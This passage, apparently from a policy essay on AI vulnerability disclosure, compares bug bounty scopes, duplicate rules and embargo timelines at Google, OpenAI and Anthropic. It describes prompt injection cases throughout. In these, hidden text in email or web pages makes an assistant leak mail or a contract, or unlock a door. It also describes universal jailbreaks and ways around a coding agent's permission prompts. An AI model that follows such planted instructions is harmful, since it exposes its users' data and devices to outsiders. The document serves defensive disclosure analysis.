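Google may pay for what a prompt injection achieves and not for the injection itself, which is almost exactly Thacker's position. That would reconcile two news reports of Google's rules that seem to conflict. SecurityWeek lists prompt injection among the exclusions, but OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two examples that qualify: an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door, and an injection that summarises all of someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker.

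Google's top reward is $20,000, for reporting a way to change a victim's account or data in one of its main products. Reporting a way to steal sensitive data from those products earns up to $15,000. Google also pays for reports of persistent manipulation of a victim's "AI environment", which seems to include planting false memories.

Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which covered AI products before the new programme, accepted reports of inputs that reliably caused a security control to misclassify something, if an attacker could exploit the mistake. For example, a log entry that caused an AI security analyst to ignore an intrusion might have qualified. SecurityWeek's list of what the new programme covers has no obvious equivalent.

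OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty accepts reports of harmful misuse that "don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability". The first item on its list is an attack in which a third party's text takes over a user's agent and makes it leak sensitive information or do something harmful. The attack on the email assistant was of this kind, and the CVE definition can cover it. A report to the safety programme may therefore still describe a security vulnerability.

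It is also hard to tell from outside which of OpenAI's two programmes covers a flaw. The security programme covers flaws that let users reach data beyond their permissions, but a stolen file could come under either programme, depending on whether the thief misled an agent or got past a faulty access check. OpenAI's teams pass reports between the programmes, so a finder doesn't have to pick the right one. For flaws outside its list, OpenAI decides case by case and asks for "actionable, discrete remediation steps", so a flaw that is easy to fix has a better chance of a reward.

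Anthropic limits its public bounty to "vulnerabilities in our infrastructure and code" and excludes issues with the content of a model's responses. A hostile email that gets a coding agent to run a command involves both the model's response and the code around it. Anthropic doesn't explain in its terms how it would classify this, but it welcomes reports of ways to bypass the permission prompt in Claude Code, its coding agent. It excludes one risky Claude Code mode, in which the user accepts all file edits in advance. If other software later runs one of the edited files, Anthropic considers that the user's responsibility. This resembles the CVE exclusion for well-documented changes by an authorised user, and it is reasonable as long as users understand what the mode allows.

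### Why a bounty's scope is not a definition

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a new jailbreak that extracts detailed information about biological threats. The jailbreak must be "universal", meaning that it works across a wide range of prompts. The same jailbreak would earn nothing in Anthropic's public bounty, although it is the same kind of flaw in both programs.

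Bounties also exclude some flaws that are plainly vulnerabilities. Anthropic's public terms rule out denial-of-service attacks, most of which harm availability, and widely publicised flaws for which no patch exists. Publicised flaws without a patch are among the most serious for customers, but Anthropic has no reason to pay for reports of what is already widely known. The terms also rule out compromises that involve an insider, so a flaw like the one in Google's Dialogflow, where the most likely attacker worked for the customer, might not qualify.

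In October 2026, Google suspended its bug bounty for open-source software until 2027 because it was receiving more and more automated reports, most of them invalid (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). The suspension did not change whether a flaw in Google's open-source projects counts as a vulnerability.

A bounty's scope lists what a company is willing to buy, which depends on its budget, whether staff can check the reports, and how many people would claim the same reward. Google's older abuse rules do attempt a definition, though, by contrasting vulnerabilities, which require a fix, with "abuse risks", which are often inherent to a feature. Google's example of an abuse risk is an app that lets people look up their contacts an unlimited number of times, so that a spammer can build a large database of users. But adding a limit would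 ordinarily count as a fix. The contrast mostly separates flaws that a company can fix without removing a feature from those it can only make harder to exploit, and the CVE definition doesn't depend on that difference.

Judging by bounty rewards, which are a limited measure, few vendors with public rewards for AI flaws in the Edinburgh study treat them as less serious than other flaws. Of the 33 bounties with such rewards, 20 used the same scale for both, nine mostly paid more for AI flaws, and four paid less.

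A bounty program's scope affects which flaws become public, because few people will spend weeks on a flaw that nobody pays for. A supplier that assigns its own CVE identifiers should decide whether a flaw gets one separately from whether to pay a reward, because a report that earns no reward may still describe a vulnerability that customers need to know about.

### Finding who can repair the flaw

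In the invented case of the document assistant, hidden instructions on a web page made the assistant send a customer's contract to an outsider. Suppose a security researcher has discovered this flaw. The researcher could report it to the company that made the model, the company that supplies the assistant, or a third company that supplies the assistant's web tool.

The model's maker is often the easiest to approach. In the Edinburgh study, 48% of model providers had a policy covering AI flaws, compared with 17% of other vendors. But the maker may have no control over the assistant. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, for example, doesn't cover systems that third parties operate, and tells researchers to follow those parties' procedures. Piao and colleagues recommend that application vendors either accept reports and forward the relevant ones to the model's maker, or disclose which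 AI services they use so researchers know where to report flaws.

It is usually best to contact the assistant's supplier first, because it chose to let the tool send files without approval and can reverse that decision by itself. The tool's supplier also needs to know if the tool ignored a restriction the assistant had set. If the same text works in several unrelated applications, the model's maker should be told too, even if the maker can only reduce the success rate.

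When many products share a standard, people can easily blame the wrong company for a flaw. Matthews (November 2026) reported in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* that the firm Alt Security had found dozens of flaws in software built around the Model Context Protocol, a standard Anthropic introduced. The researchers reported no breach of Anthropic's own systems, and one of the products whose security checks they bypassed came from Amazon's cloud business. Alt Security said that fixes existed for the five flaws it had made public, but many of those it had reported privately were still awaiting fixes. If the flaws are in the products, a change by Anthropic alone won't fix them.

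*Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* is Anthropic's policy for flaws it finds in other people's software. When a vulnerability pattern affects many projects at once, Anthropic aims to give every maintainer the information they need before it publishes anything. This is fair to the maintainers, but each additional recipient makes a leak more likely, and one slow project can delay warnings to the other projects' users.

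### Proving it to an overloaded supplier

The researcher next has to prove the flaw without harming anyone. Google and Anthropic both forbid attacks on other people's accounts, so the researcher has to act as both attacker and victim, using their own account and a made-up contract.

Even a good demonstration may not convince the vendor. Brown and Jaycox report that Google's staff sometimes can't reproduce a flaw from a well-written report with a clear screen recording. Closely related models can respond differently to the same input, and a flaw can disappear and return as a model's training changes. When staff test an attack and it fails, they can't tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the attack works only once in a hundred attempts.

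Anthropic's jailbreak programme avoids part of this problem by giving participants free access to a version that matches its latest live model and filters. Other vendors could do the same for agents by offering a test account with invented data and a fixed model version, so that the vendor and the person reporting the flaw are at least testing the same system.

Vendors have become less patient because of the increase in reports in 2026. AI tools now find many ordinary software bugs, but they also make it easy to write up bugs that don't exist. At a forum in July 2026, some participants told the CVE Program that they were receiving at least ten times as many reports as before. Obvious nonsense is becoming rarer, but many reports now look professional even when they are wrong, so staff have to check them properly. Participants also complained about reports that ignored what a product was designed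 to trust. This mistake is especially easy to make with an assistant that strangers are supposed to be able to influence.

Reports of prompt injection are probably harder to check than most, because confirming one can take dozens of trials. A supplier with a long queue will want a quick test. OpenAI's 50% threshold is quick to apply, but it excludes rarer attacks that would still be practical to exploit. Anthropic's terms require a working demonstration and allow the company to close theoretical reports from scanners or AI tools. The CVE Program's trial scheme for AI companies that discover bugs requires them to supply reproducible evidence and have a person validate each finding. That seems fair when a company can generate thousands of reports, but an individual who has found one unreliable injection may not be able to run the hundred trials needed to show how often it works.

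### Telling duplicates apart

Suppose a second researcher reports that different hidden text makes the same document assistant leak the contract. The vendor can fix the web tool and then retry the second attack. If the contract no longer leaks, the second report was a duplicate, even though the attack was worded differently.

Bounty terms can obscure this difference. Anthropic pays one bounty for several vulnerabilities with "one underlying issue". The rule is sensible if that issue is the missing approval in a particular tool. But if it is the model's tendency to follow strangers' instructions, nearly every prompt injection is a duplicate of the first one reported, and Thacker complains about this reading.

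Vulnerabilities are harder to count when one repair fixes several, as with the permission requests in Claude Code. As of May 2026, Anthropic was working on a single project to fix the various ways around these requests, and it warned that it would probably close reports of new ones as duplicates if the project would fix them. It makes sense not to pay separately for ten bugs that one repair will remove. But if each bug could have been repaired separately, separate identifiers would fit the CVE rules better, and a customer with an older version might be exposed to only some of the bugs. The supplier should therefore record each bug even if it pays for only one.

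Jailbreaks are harder to count because there is often no specific tool or filter at fault. Two differently worded jailbreaks may exploit the same tendency in the model, but this is hard to check. Retraining the model against one and testing the other would give some evidence, but retraining changes so much else that the result could be a coincidence.

### Secrecy without a complete fix

In *coordinated disclosure*, the finder reports a flaw privately and agrees with the vendor when to publish it. The period of secrecy, or embargo, gives the vendor time to release a fix before attackers learn about the flaw. This arrangement assumes a fix will eventually exist.

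Embargoes for ordinary software are becoming shorter. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the company's usual limit from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports made in January 2027. Anthropic argues that when one model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too, so secrecy protects users for less time. It also expects models to help maintainers write fixes faster. Maintainers who are making progress can get another 14 days, and Anthropic will negotiate a separate schedule for flaws that require a change to a technical standard.

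Repairs to AI products have often taken much longer than 30 days. Microsoft took about four months to repair EchoLeak, and Google took about seven to finish repairing Dialogflow. If Aim Labs had published EchoLeak after 30 days, attackers would have had roughly three months to use it. But Microsoft's customers could have spent those months keeping outside email away from Copilot, if they had a setting for it. The better choice depends on whether customers can protect themselves, which the finder often can't tell from outside the company.

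For the document assistant, the researcher and the supplier can treat the parts of the flaw separately. The supplier can add an approval step to the web tool within weeks, so an ordinary embargo makes sense for the details of the attack through that tool. Attackers already know that a web page can mislead the model, so that fact needs no embargo. If the supplier can't fully repair something, the embargo should end when customers can protect themselves, such as by switching off the tool, or by a fixed date, whichever comes first. Without that date, the supplier could use the lack of a complete fix as an excuse for permanent secrecy. Once the embargo ends, the researcher can describe the conditions for the attack without publishing the text that worked.

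Vendors don't always accept the deadlines they set for others. When Anthropic finds a flaw in someone else's software, it normally publishes after a fixed number of days. When an outsider finds one in Anthropic's products, Anthropic asks them, in the terms of its public bounty, to disclose nothing until it agrees in writing. The terms include no deadline of their own for that agreement, though they refer finders to the guidelines of HackerOne, the platform that hosts the bounty. Anthropic also writes that it fully supports researchers' right to publish, but this would be more convincing if it set a deadline. Brown and Jaycox describe Google's approach as "we buy bugs, not silence", though Google requires finders to allow time for a fix if they want a reward.

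### The case for publishing injections at once

*There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, a post from April 2025, objects to using this process for prompt injection at all. The post argues that when a supplier blocks one hostile prompt, another turns up, often on the same day. Announcing a "fix" for the first gives customers a false sense of security and hides the real problem, which is that an attacker who controls an agent can do anything the agent can do for its user. Every agent trades off power against risk, and customers can't judge that tradeoff unless they see what can go wrong.

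The post therefore proposes treating injections like malware. Security companies share a fingerprint of each new malicious program as soon as they can, so that everyone can block it. Nobody privately reports the program to Microsoft as a flaw in Windows, or believes that sharing the fingerprint has fixed Windows. The post does accept private disclosure for mistakes in an agent's architecture, which suppliers can make without realising it.

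The argument about false security is strong, because a supplier that only updates its filter to recognise one sentence has not repaired much and would mislead people by closing the report as fixed. But the comparison with malware has two weaknesses. A malware fingerprint identifies a file without giving anyone a working copy, whereas an injection is just text, so publishing enough to recognise a reworded version may also give attackers most of what they need. Defenders also usually share malware that criminals are already using, but criminals may not know about a researcher's new injection.

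An injection is also hard to separate from the architecture it exploits. In EchoLeak, Microsoft could fix the link filter and close the Teams route, and publishing the attack before those fixes would have exposed its customers for little benefit. In practice, then, the post and its opponents disagree mainly about injections that reveal no fixable mistake. Even for those, a researcher should contact the vendor first, because only the vendor may know whether a fix exists. If the vendor replies that the product works as intended, little remains to keep secret, and customers have a good reason to hear about the injection.

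### Repairs that customers never see

If the document assistant runs on the supplier's own servers, the supplier can repair it for everyone at once. With ordinary software, Anthropic waits 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install the patch. Users of a hosted service have nothing to install, so the supplier can publish the details immediately unless other products share the flaw.

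The supplier may not publish anything, but its customers still need to know whether a contract might have leaked before the repair. A useful notice would give the dates when the service was exposed, the kind of data an attacker could have reached, and whether the supplier has searched its logs for attacks. Dates can replace version numbers, as they did for the Proofpoint spam filter.

The notice should also explain what the supplier changed. A new approval step stays in place until somebody removes it, but if the supplier only replaced the model with one that resisted the attack in testing, the flaw could return with the next model. Google's staff have similarly seen flaws come and go. A customer who knows that the supplier only replaced the model can repeat the test after each update or switch off the web tool.

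Sometimes the supplier responds to a report by adding a warning to its documentation. Anthropic pays $100, at its discretion, for reports that lead to this. A warning can help new customers, but it can also affect whether the behaviour counts as a vulnerability, because the CVE rules let a CNA decide that an insecure default isn't one if it is well documented and widely known. A supplier could therefore weaken the case for a CVE identifier without making the product safer. Existing customers probably won't see a warning added to the documentation, so the supplier should send serious warnings to them directly.

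### Proposals for a wider system

Many harmful failures of AI systems will never fit a process for security vulnerabilities. In the Edinburgh study, Piao and colleagues linked 320 public incidents to the vendors in their sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of the vendors accepted reports of these problems. The incidents come largely from news reports, which cover visible harms more than quiet data leaks, so the true share of these problems may be lower. Still, someone who finds that a model treats one group of applicants unfairly often has no formal way to report it.

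Several people have proposed a broader system for reporting "flaws", whether or not they are security vulnerabilities. *Safe harbor and the future of AI flaw reporting*, which Ellis wrote for the bounty company Bugcrowd, calls for standard protections for researchers, better infrastructure for reports, and coordinated disclosure. Researchers do need protection, though Bugcrowd would probably gain business from these changes. A *safe harbour* is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Piao and colleagues found that 67% of the policies that mention AI include one, compared with 18% of the others. They also describe calls for a standard report format, a way to pass reports along the supply chain, and coverage of bias and misuse.

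A broader system would help with prompt injection in particular. A finder could report that an agent was misled without first proving that the problem meets the definition of a vulnerability, and the supplier could decide later whether it needs a CVE identifier. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty already works roughly like this within one company.

Vendors have objected mainly to paying bounties for reports about a model's answers. Google told researchers that it doesn't consider a reward programme "the right format for addressing content-related issues", and it directs them to the reporting functions in its products. OpenAI has argued that these problems need substantial research and a broader approach than fixing one report at a time. These objections have some merit, because bias is a pattern across many answers, so a single biased answer proves very little. If vendors paid for each bad answer,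 there would always be more to report. Vendors that already struggle with false reports of ordinary bugs would struggle even more with a category that has no clear limits.

These arguments are stronger against paying for every report than against collecting reports. Piao and colleagues recommend separate reporting channels for content problems, monitoring for trends, and sharing data so that outsiders can study the harm. They don't ask suppliers to add content problems to their bounties. An organisation that received reports about many suppliers could also notice when the same failure affects several models, which no single supplier is well placed to see.

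Model makers could tell each other about such failures directly, and Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* proposes a process for disclosing significant risks and ways to reduce them. Anthropic's jailbreak programme makes it harder for outsiders to warn other companies, because participants sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers even jailbreaks Anthropic has already dealt with. A participant who finds a jailbreak that also works on a competitor's model would need Anthropic's consent before warning the competitor. But in its public bounty, Anthropic promises never to stop researchers from reporting similar flaws to other companies, and it could extend that promise to jailbreaks.
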